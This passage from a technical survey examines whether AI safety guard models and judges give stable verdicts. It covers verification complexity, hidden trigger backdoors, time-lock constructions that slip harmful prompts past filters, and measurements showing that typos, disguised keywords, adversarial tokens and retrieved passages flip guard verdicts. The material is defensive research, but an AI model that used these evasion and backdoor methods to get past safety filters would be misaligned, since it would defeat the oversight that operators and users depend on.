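where the minimum is over the classifiers h in the class and e is the permitted excess error. For example, let r = 0.1, γ = 0.2 and e = 1%. If the best classifier in the class has a robust error of 3% at radius 0.12, the learner must achieve at most 4% at radius 0.1. (This tolerance is a concession to the learner and does not mean that verdicts survive every small change.) Ashtiani and colleagues argue that little is lost, because the choice of r is somewhat arbitrary anyway.

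The concession greatly reduces the number of examples needed. For a class with VC dimension v in a space of dimension d, a complex algorithm needs d·v·log(1 + 1/γ)/e² examples, ignoring constants and smaller factors. A simpler method adds random noise to the training data and takes a majority vote around each new input, but its bound contains (1 + 1/γ) raised to a power proportional to d. If γ = 0.2 and the power is exactly d = 100, this factor is about 10⁷⁸, while d·log(1 + 1/γ) is about 180.

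Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, get a bound that is linear in v, d and log(1/γ) with a simple algorithm. When some classifier in the class has no robust error at the larger radius, it has two steps:

1. Choose a classifier from the class that has the fewest robust errors on the examples at radius (1 + γ)r.
2. Label each new input by the majority verdict of that classifier within a distance of γr.

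Robust training on a limited number of examples can leave small pockets of wrong verdicts near an input. The proof uses a finite set of test points in each large ball, chosen so that any pocket above a certain size contains at least one. A classifier that is right at all the test points can therefore have only small pockets of errors. A ball of radius γr around an altered input still fits inside the large ball, and if the pockets are small enough, the majority verdict in that smaller ball is correct.

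Bhattacharjee and colleagues had shown that a version of the first step is enough if every point lies in some ball on which the classifier assigns a single label. The 2025 algorithm works without this condition. It returns a smoothed member of the class, which may lie outside the class. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that for some classes with a VC dimension of only 1, no tolerant learner can always succeed if it must return a member of the class.

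These guarantees are relative to the best classifier, so if the best possible robust error at the larger radius is 40%, the learner only has to get close to 40%. The required number of examples is also impractical for large models. With v = 1 billion, d = 1,000, γ = 0.2 and e = 0.05, the formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁴ examples. Each robust training step may also be computationally hard.

### Which premises hold for safety verdicts on text

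The theorems and measurements above concern images or abstract spaces, so applying them to guard models requires some inference. People can word the same harmful request in very many ways, but these wordings are a minute share of all possible strings. If a request has 20 tokens and each has five acceptable alternatives, there are about 10¹⁴ wordings, while a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of that length. A bound for evenly spread data is therefore not informative about such requests.

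Mahloujifar and colleagues also have a result for changed tokens, but it assumes that the tokens are independent. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of such texts, changing 31 of 100 tokens is enough to reach a misclassified text from 99% of them. For texts of 1,000 tokens, 96 changes are enough. This result does not apply directly to real prompts, because their words depend strongly on each other, and replacing 31 of 100 tokens is not a small change. The general theorem does not require independence, so it could still apply if real prompts are concentrated in some other way.

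The gap between classes is also missing when the perturbation budget is a number of edits. The one-word question pairs from Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues and the paired captions in *MiSCHiEF* show this. But the researchers designed these pairs to be close together, so the pairs don't show how common such neighbours are in ordinary use.

Recent training methods are designed to make guards sensitive to these differences. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) trains a guard on pairs that share a topic and sensitive vocabulary but differ in intent. Without such pairs, a guard can learn to react to keywords, which catches most harmful requests but also blocks journalists, teachers and people seeking help. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), both prompts in a pair concern the same event or institution, but one asks for an explanation and the other for persuasion. Training on these pairs sharply reduced wrongful refusals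 near the boundary, while refusals of harmful requests stayed high. These results measure sensitivity to intent and don't test the geometric premises.

Neither set of theorems therefore seems to settle whether a text classifier can be robust. Prompts make up too small a share of all strings for the bounds on evenly spread data to rule out robustness, but some safe prompts are too close to unsafe ones for the theorems about separated classes to guarantee it. A guard could still be robust on clear-cut prompts that are many edits away from any prompt with the opposite label.

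Safety classifiers may also face the conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues describe, though this is an analogy, not a measurement. Sensitive words resemble the weak features because they correlate with harm but are easy to change. The user's purpose is more informative, but a prompt may not reveal it reliably, which corresponds to p < 1.

The premise that classifiers make some errors is much easier to support, because people disagree about the right verdict. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled 1,050 pairs of prompts and replies. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, and they agreed on 92.57% of the pairs. Any classifier must disagree with one of them on each remaining pair, so its average error rate against the two is at least 3.7%. This is well above the 0.42% that the sphere example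 requires.

Disagreement is more common on borderline prompts. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected new labels for prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified, and 27.5% of the labels changed between safe and harmful, though these prompts are harder than ordinary traffic. When annotators disagreed on a four-point scale of harm, they usually differed by one step, and they agreed most on the clearest cases. In the theorem by Pal and colleagues, overlap between the classes adds to the upper bound on robust error. If 10% of the prompts in each class lay within 2ε of the other class's set, the bound would be 10% plus δ.

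Better labelling would remove some of this overlap. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) attributes disagreements between annotators to mistakes in following the task, ambiguous policies and differences in values, for example about sexual information. An operator can correct mistakes and clarify a policy, but people with different values may still disagree about the same reply.

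If the budget allowed only rewordings with the same meaning, the gap would return, provided that people judged equivalent prompts alike. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tests whether people's harm ratings meet this condition, and counts the ratings as inconsistent when they differ too much between equivalent prompts. If such inconsistencies are common in a guard's training data, the guard has no stable set of labels to learn.

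Tolerant learning also helps less with edits than with continuous distances. Edits come in whole numbers, so for a learner that must withstand one edit, the smallest useful γ is 1. The learner is then compared with the best classifier that withstands two edits, which may be much less accurate.

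## How hard it is to check that a verdict is stable

A stable classifier may exist even if nobody can confirm that a given classifier is stable. Stability may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always correctly determine whether a classifier is stable. Or an algorithm may exist but take too long to be practical.

Stability is decidable for a guard model of fixed size that reads prompts of limited length, because the number of prompts is finite and one could try them all. But a guard that classifies 1,000 prompts a second would need 60 years to check the 1.9 trillion variants of a 20-token prompt with two changed tokens, and about 36 million years to check the variants with three. The practical question is whether a checker can do much better than trying every variant.

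### A range of inputs

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classifies how hard such checks are for networks of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0. The inputs are lists of numbers, such as embeddings, and the allowed perturbations can form a box, in which each number varies within a fixed range. Checking that the network gives the same verdict on every input in the box is co-NP-complete.

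A problem is in co-NP if every "no" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, "no" means the verdict is not stable, and the proof is a list of which ReLU units are switched on at some input with a different verdict. Once we fix that list, the network only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results, so linear programming can quickly confirm that such an input exists. Finding the right list is hard because 1,000 units allow about 10³⁰¹ of them.

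"Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other in co-NP. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of m clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. A fast algorithm that always solved this task would also solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, which would mean that P = NP. Wurm's network works as follows:

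1. Each variable a gets an input z, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The value of "a" is 2z − 1 and the value of "not a" is 1 − 2z, both cut off so that they stay between 0 and 1.
2. The value of a clause is the sum of its parts, cut off at 1.
3. The network's score is the sum of the values of all m clauses.

If every z is 0 or 1, the score is the number of satisfied clauses. For any other input, rounding each z to 0 or 1 never lowers the score. Suppose the verdict is unsafe when the score exceeds m − ½. Then an unsafe input exists exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the whole formula.

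We can read this as a question about local robustness. At the centre of the box, where every z is ½, every part is 0, so the score is 0 and the verdict is safe. This verdict is locally robust to changes of up to ½ in each input exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast and always correct robustness checker could therefore quickly decide whether a logical formula has a solution.

### Planted triggers

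Someone who supplies training data can plant a trigger, a pattern that forces a chosen verdict on any input that contains it. A guard with such a backdoor might label any prompt that contains a certain phrase as safe. To detect the backdoor, a checker must determine whether some pattern makes the guard label every input containing it as safe.

Detecting a trigger is harder than checking robustness because a proposed trigger is difficult to check. Even an operator who is given the phrase still has to show that it works on every prompt, which is a co-NP problem. For triggers that occupy fixed positions and use a finite set of symbols, Wurm proves that detection is complete for Σ₂ᴾ. This class is one level above co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most specialists doubt, no method that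 calls a robustness checker a polynomial number of times can always give the right answer.

Some detection methods search over continuous values instead of symbols, so they can find triggers that no permitted input could produce. The formula "a or not a", for example, is true for both values of a. In Wurm's network, neither 0 nor 1 keeps the score down, so no trigger made of permitted symbols exists. But an input of ½ makes both "a" and "not a" false, and the score drops to 0. A continuous search would report this input as a trigger even though the network is clean. Wurm suggests that this may be why such methods often reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. A search over a guard's embeddings could go wrong in the same way, since most embeddings correspond to no token. It is an open question whether the continuous problem is as hard as the one with symbols.

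### Uncertain weights

Checking becomes a different kind of problem if the weights can vary, because the unknowns then multiply each other and the conditions become polynomial. Suppose a network has two layers that each multiply by one weight, so that y = w₂·w₁·x. If the weights are fixed at 2 and 3, then y = 6x, and any linear condition on y is a linear condition on x. If instead x is fixed at 1 and the weights vary, then y = w₂·w₁, and the condition y = 1 describes a curve. Each further layer adds another unknown factor to the product.

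For ReLU networks, Wurm proves that checking whether the output stays within bounds for all weights in given ranges is complete for ∀ℝ. This means it is as hard as checking whether a set of polynomial conditions holds for all real numbers. Tarski proved that an algorithm can settle all such questions, so this one is decidable. But exact verifiers for input ranges rely on linear arithmetic, and just adding the weights as unknowns makes the problem nonlinear.

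The problem is this hard even for a single fixed input. Narrowing the ranges doesn't help in general, because the result still holds when their width shrinks like any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights. The proof needs some weights that the network uses in two places, and transformers have many of these because they apply the same weights to every token. It is not known how hard the problem is when only one weight can change.

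An operator who has already quantized a guard is in a better position because the new weights are known. Checking the compressed guard and comparing it with the original then involve only fixed networks, although proving that two ReLU networks always give the same output is also co-NP-complete.

| Question about a ReLU network | Form | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is the verdict the same throughout a range of inputs? | for every input | co-NP-complete |
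| Do two networks always give the same output? | for every input | co-NP-complete |
| Does some trigger (made of symbols) force a verdict? | there is a trigger, for every input | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Does every input have a close neighbour with another verdict? | for every input, there is a change | in Π₂ᴾ (same level as Σ₂ᴾ); hardness open |
| Does the output stay within bounds for a range of weights? | for all weights, for every input | ∀ℝ-complete |

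### Hard problems and easy cases

These results show that, on the usual assumptions (such as P ≠ NP), no fast algorithm is right about every network. The networks in the proofs encode logical puzzles, so the results don't establish that any particular guard is hard to check, and a trained guard might be much easier. For example, Kezins and colleagues' exact check of a classification head was fast because the head is little more than a weighted sum. Lipschitz bounds are fast because they are not exact, and they may fail to certify a verdict that is stable.

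Hard cases can arise even without finely tuned weights. Wurm cites a result by Mojtaba Soltanalian that adding a little random noise to every weight does not make exact ReLU verification easy on average, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly.

Transformers may be harder still. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a transformer encoder accepts at least one input, where accepting could mean, for a guard, giving the verdict "unsafe". This problem is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. It becomes decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, which real hardware uses, but in some settings it is NEXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists even if P = NP.

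### Filters with less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that, for some language models, no fast filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which a sender can create quickly but nobody else can solve without a long series of steps, even with many computers working in parallel.

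In the best-known puzzle, the solver squares a number t times and after each squaring keeps only the remainder on division by n. The sender has a shortcut because they know the two primes whose product is n. For example, suppose n = 77 = 7 × 11, the starting number is 2 and t = 10. The solver gets 16 after ten squarings. The sender divides 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then computes 2⁴ = 16 in two squarings. Real puzzles use much larger numbers and far more steps.

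The proof starts from a program that uses random choices to write innocent prompts. Ball and colleagues replace the random choices with an encrypted harmful request that can only be decrypted by solving a puzzle. Encrypted text looks random, so the resulting prompts look like the innocent ones. They then construct a model that recovers the choices from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. To recognise such a prompt, a filter would also have to solve the puzzle, which it doesn't have time to do.

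The filter may learn in advance from data and from querying the model. In use, it lacks full access to the model's weights and must be much faster than the model. If the puzzle takes about t steps to solve, the theorem covers filters that need far fewer than t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and t were a trillion, the filter would have well under a million steps. The theorem therefore may not apply to a filter with a tenth of the main model's computing power.

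A filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues respond that the operator would then have to ask whether the filter itself is trustworthy, and if it is, could use it in place of the model. But the operator can also check the model's output. In the proof, the model answers the hidden request just as it would have answered the plain one, so a filter that detects harmful text would catch the answer. Ball and colleagues separately prove a theorem about output filters that holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. But it assumes that the harm in the output is itself hidden behind a puzzle, and they note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

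Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but they take the result as a warning against overconfidence in filters. The theorem rules out a fast prompt filter that works for every possible model, but we can infer little from it about a filter built for one ordinary model. It also concerns accuracy more than stability. In the theorem, the filter gives innocent and harmful prompts nearly the same distribution of verdicts, so it could be perfectly stable and still fail to tell them apart.

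### Backdoors that no test can find

Under similar assumptions, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer could produce a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though every input has a close neighbour with a different verdict. Wurm points out that this result and the Σ₂ᴾ result do not imply each other, because the backdoor result concerns a particular construction and the Σ₂ᴾ result concerns the worst case over all networks.

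Whether a backdoor can be hidden this way depends on how the trainer plants it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only influence the labels of training data cannot hide a trigger rule this way. If training on the poisoned labels teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by running the same training. In tests on four language models, both attacker and defender could learn a rule based on one secret position, but neither did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which the proof doesn't provide. The limit doesn't apply to the attacker in Goldwasser and colleagues' work, who tampers with the random numbers used in training or changes the finished model.

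### Verdicts on arbitrary programs

If a safety classifier has to judge arbitrary programs, there may be no correct algorithm for it. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever produce an unsafe reply. Given any program Q that prints nothing, we can write a new program that runs Q and then prints an unsafe reply. The new program is unsafe exactly when Q stops, so such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This limit applies only to questions about what programs do, and a checker can easily decide whether a program's code is under 100 lines long.

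The theorem does not apply to a fixed network with bounded inputs, because the network always stops and a checker could run it on every input. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts this but adds that the exception is narrow. Exhaustive search can settle whether one finite system has a safety property, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds in all finite systems, as Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

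Gumbau Mezquita also considers programs that rewrite themselves, which is a question about the stability of a verdict on a whole system. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program into its successor. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the successor has the same safety status, given three conditions on Φ:

- What the successor does depends only on what the original program does.
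- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.
- A program that never answers anything, which counts as unsafe here, has an unsafe successor.

The proof is Rice's theorem again, because "keeps its safety status under Φ" is itself a property of the function that a program computes.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next rewrite, but the paper's own example contradicts this. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ produces a successor that answers no input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, which makes the outcome trivial to predict. An algorithm here is unable to decide only whether the original program was safe.

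For other rules, no algorithm can always predict the new verdict. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 to input 0, and its successor will treat input 0 as the original treated input 1. Predicting the new verdict then requires predicting whether an arbitrary program answers 0 to input 1, which is undecidable. An operator who fine-tunes a guard has an easier task because the result is another fixed network with bounded inputs.

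### Accepting either answer near the threshold

Questions about real numbers can also be undecidable, but often only because they require an exact answer. Suppose we want to know whether every point in a box scores above a threshold of 0.5. A computer can calculate the lowest score in the box to any accuracy we like. But if that score is exactly 0.5, no finite accuracy rules out a slightly higher value, so the calculation never ends.

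Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, avoid this by allowing a small band, of width δ, in which either answer is acceptable. They prove that there is an algorithm which takes any δ > 0 and any statement about computable real functions whose variables have bounded ranges, and correctly returns one of two answers:

- The statement is true.
- The statement becomes false if we tighten its inequalities by δ.

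With δ = 0.01, the algorithm reports either that every point in the box scores above 0.5 or that some point scores 0.51 or less. If the lowest score is 0.504, both reports are true and it may return either. It can choose by calculating the lowest score to within 0.0025 and comparing the result with 0.505. If the result is at least 0.505, the true value is above 0.5; otherwise, it is below 0.51. As the lowest score rises, the algorithm's answer must still switch from the second report to the first, and it does so where both are true.

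The same idea works on a number that Gao and colleagues use to show that the exact question can be undecidable. The number encodes the halting problem. It is 2⁻ᵗ if a certain program stops at step t and 0 if the program never stops, so deciding whether it is positive means deciding whether the program stops. With δ = 0.001, running the program for ten steps is enough. If the program has stopped by then, the number is positive; otherwise, the number is at most 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, which is below δ.

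The theorem applies to a guard's score but not directly to its verdict, because every computable function of real numbers is continuous and the verdict is not. The ranges must also be bounded, because otherwise some questions are undecidable even with the band. When the lowest score lies outside the band, the algorithm's result also answers the exact question. But where the exact question is undecidable, no algorithm can always tell whether a statement lies outside the band.

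The band matters for networks that use exponentials, which appear in attention and the sigmoid function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and Barrett, 2023) proves that deciding exact questions about networks with sigmoid or similar units is equivalent to a problem of Tarski's that was still open at the time. *Verisig* (2018) shows that, with a band, an algorithm can decide whether some input in a range leads a sigmoid network to a given output. Finding the answer can still be slow, because Isac and colleagues prove that the approximate problem is NP-complete.

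## Measured stability of guard models and safety judges

Nobody can verify a full-sized guard model against every small change, so most evidence about the stability of guards comes from experiments. Researchers typically give a guard two versions of each item, which it should treat alike, and measure the flip rate, which is the share of items whose verdict changes. A guard that calls everything safe has a flip rate of 0, so some studies also report either accuracy or the share of unsafe items missed, before and after the change.

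### Paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos measured how often guard models change their verdict on a reply when it is paraphrased. They tested a large and a small version each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. A small language model replied to prompts from ToxiGen, reworded its replies and discarded any rewordings it judged to have changed the meaning. A reply counted as flipped if at least one paraphrase got the opposite verdict from the original. The table groups replies by the score the guard gave the original wording, where 1 means safe and the threshold is 0.5.

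| Guard (billions of parameters) | Flips, score up to 0.25 | Flips, score between 0.25 and 0.75 | Flips, score from 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1) | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8) | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2) | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma (9) | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma (2) | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

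Flips in the middle group are unsurprising because the margins there are small. Flips in the first group matter more because rewording can get a text past a guard that had labelled it unsafe with high confidence.

The high percentages are easy to misread. A text counts as flipped if even one of its paraphrases flips, so if each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping, 40% of texts with ten paraphrases would count. The groups also seem to differ greatly in size. A rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 texts or so, while the 77% is 76.92% before rounding, which 10 flips out of 13 would give. Pinneri and Louizos summarise each guard by the unweighted average of its three groups, which is 44.5% for the larger Llama Guard, but the share of all texts that flipped was probably far lower.

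Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. When Pinneri and Louizos tested their filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a rating of at least 4 out of 5. Keeping only the filter's most confident answers raised this to 92%, but the filter then found just 6.5% of the true paraphrases. In one case, a sentence saying that people are required to return to their national jurisdictions scored 0.50, and "They should go back to their own country" scored 0.02. A guard could reasonably rate the second as more hostile. But a weak filter doesn't explain every difference in score, since the two refusals that scored 0.98 and 0.41 plainly mean much the same.

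### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give all paraphrases of a text a score close to a common target. The choice of target made a large difference. Using the paraphrases' average score produced the fewest flips in most groups, but it pushed scores upwards, so the guards became more consistent partly by classifying more texts as safe. Their accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of human-labelled replies, fell by about 1%.

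The target that worked best was the 25th percentile of the scores when a few paraphrases scored unusually high, the 75th when a few scored unusually low, and the 40th otherwise. With this rule, the average flip rate over the six guards fell from 36% to 15%, and average accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 66.3% to 67.9%. Both ShieldGemma models still classified fewer than half of the replies correctly, although the smaller one now had the lowest flip rate of all.

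The guards were less consistent on styles absent from their training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Training lowered the flip rate of confidently unsafe texts for all six guards, but raised the flip rate of confidently safe texts for three of them. For the larger Granite Guardian, the latter rose from 19% to 27%. If most texts are confidently safe, the overall flip rates of these three guards may have risen after training.

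Pinneri and Louizos also report that temperature scaling, which divides a guard's raw scores by a constant, cut flips in ShieldGemma's middle group from 50% to 3%. But this rescaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it changes no verdicts and only moves texts between groups in the table.

### Documents added to the context

*RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often guards change their verdict on a query when related passages are added alongside it. Five guards classified 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five related passages from Wikipedia, as in a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. The guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two open OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, prompted to act as guards. Adding the passages flipped 10.9% of verdicts on average, from 3% for the most stable guard to 24% for Llama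 Guard 4.

Most of these flips were from unsafe to safe. All the queries were harmful, so each of those flips created a miss, and each flip from safe to unsafe corrected one. Misses rose by 7.3 percentage points, so about 9.1% of queries flipped to safe and about 1.8% flipped to unsafe.

To test replies, She and colleagues collected 54,179 answers that eight models had written with the passages in their context. Each guard judged every answer with and without the passages, and 8.4% of the verdicts flipped. The guards ranked very differently on replies than on queries. GPT-oss-20B was second best on queries but worst on replies, where 15% of its verdicts flipped, while Llama Guard 4 was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on replies. Operators therefore can't assume that a guard will be stable on replies because it is stable on queries.

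A single retrieved passage caused most of the flips. For GPT-oss-20B, the flip rate on replies was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. Random Wikipedia passages also flipped verdicts, and using them instead of retrieved ones lowered the flip rate on replies by only 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the guards. Letting the GPT-oss models reason for longer helped only slightly, as did telling a guard in its instructions to expect retrieved documents.

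### Typos, disguised words and adversarial tokens

*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) compared 15 models on 100 blatantly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. Thirteen were guard models, and two were versions of Mistral, a general-purpose model, prompted to do the same job. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts the models missed.

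| Change to the prompt | Average of 15 models | Llama Guard 3 (8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 1% |
| One typo in each keyword, one kind of typo | 11 to 20% | 6 to 13% |
| The same, with the worst of five kinds for each prompt | 31% | 20% |
| Disguised keywords, worst of six kinds for each prompt | 42% | 32% |
| Euphemisms and other veiled wording | 30% | 32% |
| One adversarial token | 45% | 54% |
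| Four adversarial tokens | 96% | 100% |

The euphemisms change many words but keep the meaning. Bassani and Sanchez wrote them by hand because automatic methods often changed what the prompt asked for. They note that correcting spelling before prompts reach the guard model might undo some of the damage from typos.

IBM's four Granite Guardian models had apparently learned to treat misspelt text as suspicious, which made them look far more robust than the others on unsafe prompts. They missed at most 5% of unsafe prompts with typos, even with the worst kind of typo for each prompt. But typos also made them flag more safe prompts. Granite Guardian 3 (2) wrongly flagged 3% of safe prompts as written and 40 to 62% once they contained typos. For the other three Granite models, false alarms rose from 1% to between 7 and 27%, while none of the remaining 11 models went above 3%. A test on unsafe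 prompts alone would have rated the Granite models the most stable and missed these false alarms, which would affect people who type carelessly or are still learning English.

With 100 prompts, a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate of about 13 to 29%. Bassani and Sanchez warn that the good results may not carry over to subtler prompts, since the prompts tested were easy to recognise as unsafe.

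### New prompts and new instructions

A guard can also fail on a prompt because it does not generalise to prompts unlike those in its training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

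This 57-point gap is between different prompts, so it isn't a flip rate. It also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. A program that labelled everything safe would therefore score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a 31-point gap without any instability.

Young's totals allow an estimate of accuracy on the harmful prompts alone. The ranges below account for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

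| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | Public, harmful only | New, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90 to 91% | 29 to 36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83 to 84% | 37 to 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21 to 22% | 19 to 27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49 to 51% | 46 to 53% |

Llama Guard's 26-point gap essentially disappears on harmful prompts, where it caught about a fifth in both sets. Young praises Granite Guardian 3.2 for generalising best, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set, which is consistent but not very useful. The gap remains for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard.

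Instability seems to explain little of Qwen3Guard's gap. Young reran five of the guards with seven different templates for the instructions around the prompt. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, the smallest variation of the five, although it had the largest gap. By contrast, ShieldGemma's smaller version ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. (Equal accuracy doesn't quite prove equal verdicts. Two templates that each give 14% errors could disagree on up to 28% of the prompts, if the errors fall on different ones.)

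The new prompts mostly presented harmful requests as ordinary business or research, without explicit words. Qwen3Guard may not recognise harm in that form. Young also suspects the guards had seen the public prompts in training, but says the data can't prove it. Rewording the public prompts would help settle this, because Qwen3Guard's accuracy should drop if it had memorised them. That drop would be instability in the sense used here.

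Two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, a failure that flip rates do not measure. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of cases and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%.

### Judges of replies

Safety evaluations use another kind of classifier, called a judge. A judge is usually a language model that labels another model's replies so that researchers can report how many are unsafe. If the judge's labels are unstable, the reported rate of unsafe replies is unstable too.

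Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested six judges on replies to about 350 prompts, in English and in translations into five other languages. Each judge gave the same safety verdict across languages 85 to 97% of the time for prompts about violence and crime, and 80 to 100% of the time for prompts about financial and similar advice.

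However, agreement can be high simply because a judge gives nearly every reply the same label. On the advice replies, the judge Command-A's verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, but the verdicts of a judge that randomly labelled 99% of replies safe would match 98% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Command-A's alpha was 0.09, and its few unsafe verdicts rarely stayed unsafe after translation.

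Judges also disagree with each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges mostly accepted them. The disagreement is over policy, so running the judges more often would not remove it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between pairs of judges on the same replies.

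Larsen's experiment with 20 combinations of seed and temperature helps distinguish an unstable judge from an unstable model. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 produced the same reply under all five seeds for 154 prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. For Llama 3.1, this happened with one prompt out of 643. Larsen concludes that the judge alone caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero. The number could be higher because the check covers only identical replies.

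The "partial answer" category accounts for some of the flips. Counting partial answers as compliance lowered the average flip rate across the four models from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%. Instability was also concentrated in certain subjects. A prompt was considered unstable if the most common label covered fewer than 16 of its 20 replies. By this measure, 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Models seem to be least consistent where it is unclear what the policy should be, which is also where human annotators tend to disagree.

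For Llama 3.1, a single run agreed with the majority label of all 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts. A single run matched the majority of five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. An evaluator who runs each prompt once at a high temperature will therefore misjudge about one prompt in ten, even if the judge is perfectly consistent.

### Judges compared with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from four models, most of them produced by jailbreak attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were only slightly better than chance. Moving the threshold didn't help. For one judge, a randomly chosen harmful reply scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one between 48 and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

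These replies were unusually hard to judge. To save labour, the researchers asked people to review only replies that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful, and people considered just 1,437 of them harmful. This left out most obvious refusals, which any judge would get right, so the result doesn't mean that judges do no better than chance on ordinary replies. It also measures accuracy, not stability, since a judge could repeat the same mistakes every time.

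Adding more judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. When three judges all got a reply wrong, the fourth usually did too. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct.

### How judge errors shift a reported rate

Suppose a share p of a model's replies is truly unsafe. The judge flags a share s of the unsafe replies and, by mistake, a share f of the safe ones. The reported unsafe rate is then

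r = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

If 2% of replies are unsafe (p), and the judge flags 90% of unsafe replies (s) and 5% of safe ones (f), it flags 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7% of all replies, more than three times the true unsafe rate. If the developer halves the true rate to 1%, the flagged share falls only to 5.85%, because most of the flags are false positives, which barely change when the model improves. When unsafe replies are common, the same judge underestimates the rate. With p = 60%, it flags 56% of replies.

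An evaluator who knows s and f can recover the true rate from

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

But the result is very sensitive to f when p is small. For a reported 6.7%, the formula gives about 3.1% if f is 4%, 2% if f is 5%, and 0.8% if f is 6%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that f can also change from one model to the next, because attacks and models alter the style of the replies. Very strict standards are especially vulnerable to this problem. MLCommons gives its top grade to systems with fewer than 0.1% violations, so without correction, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in a thousand could keep a system with no violations from getting that grade.

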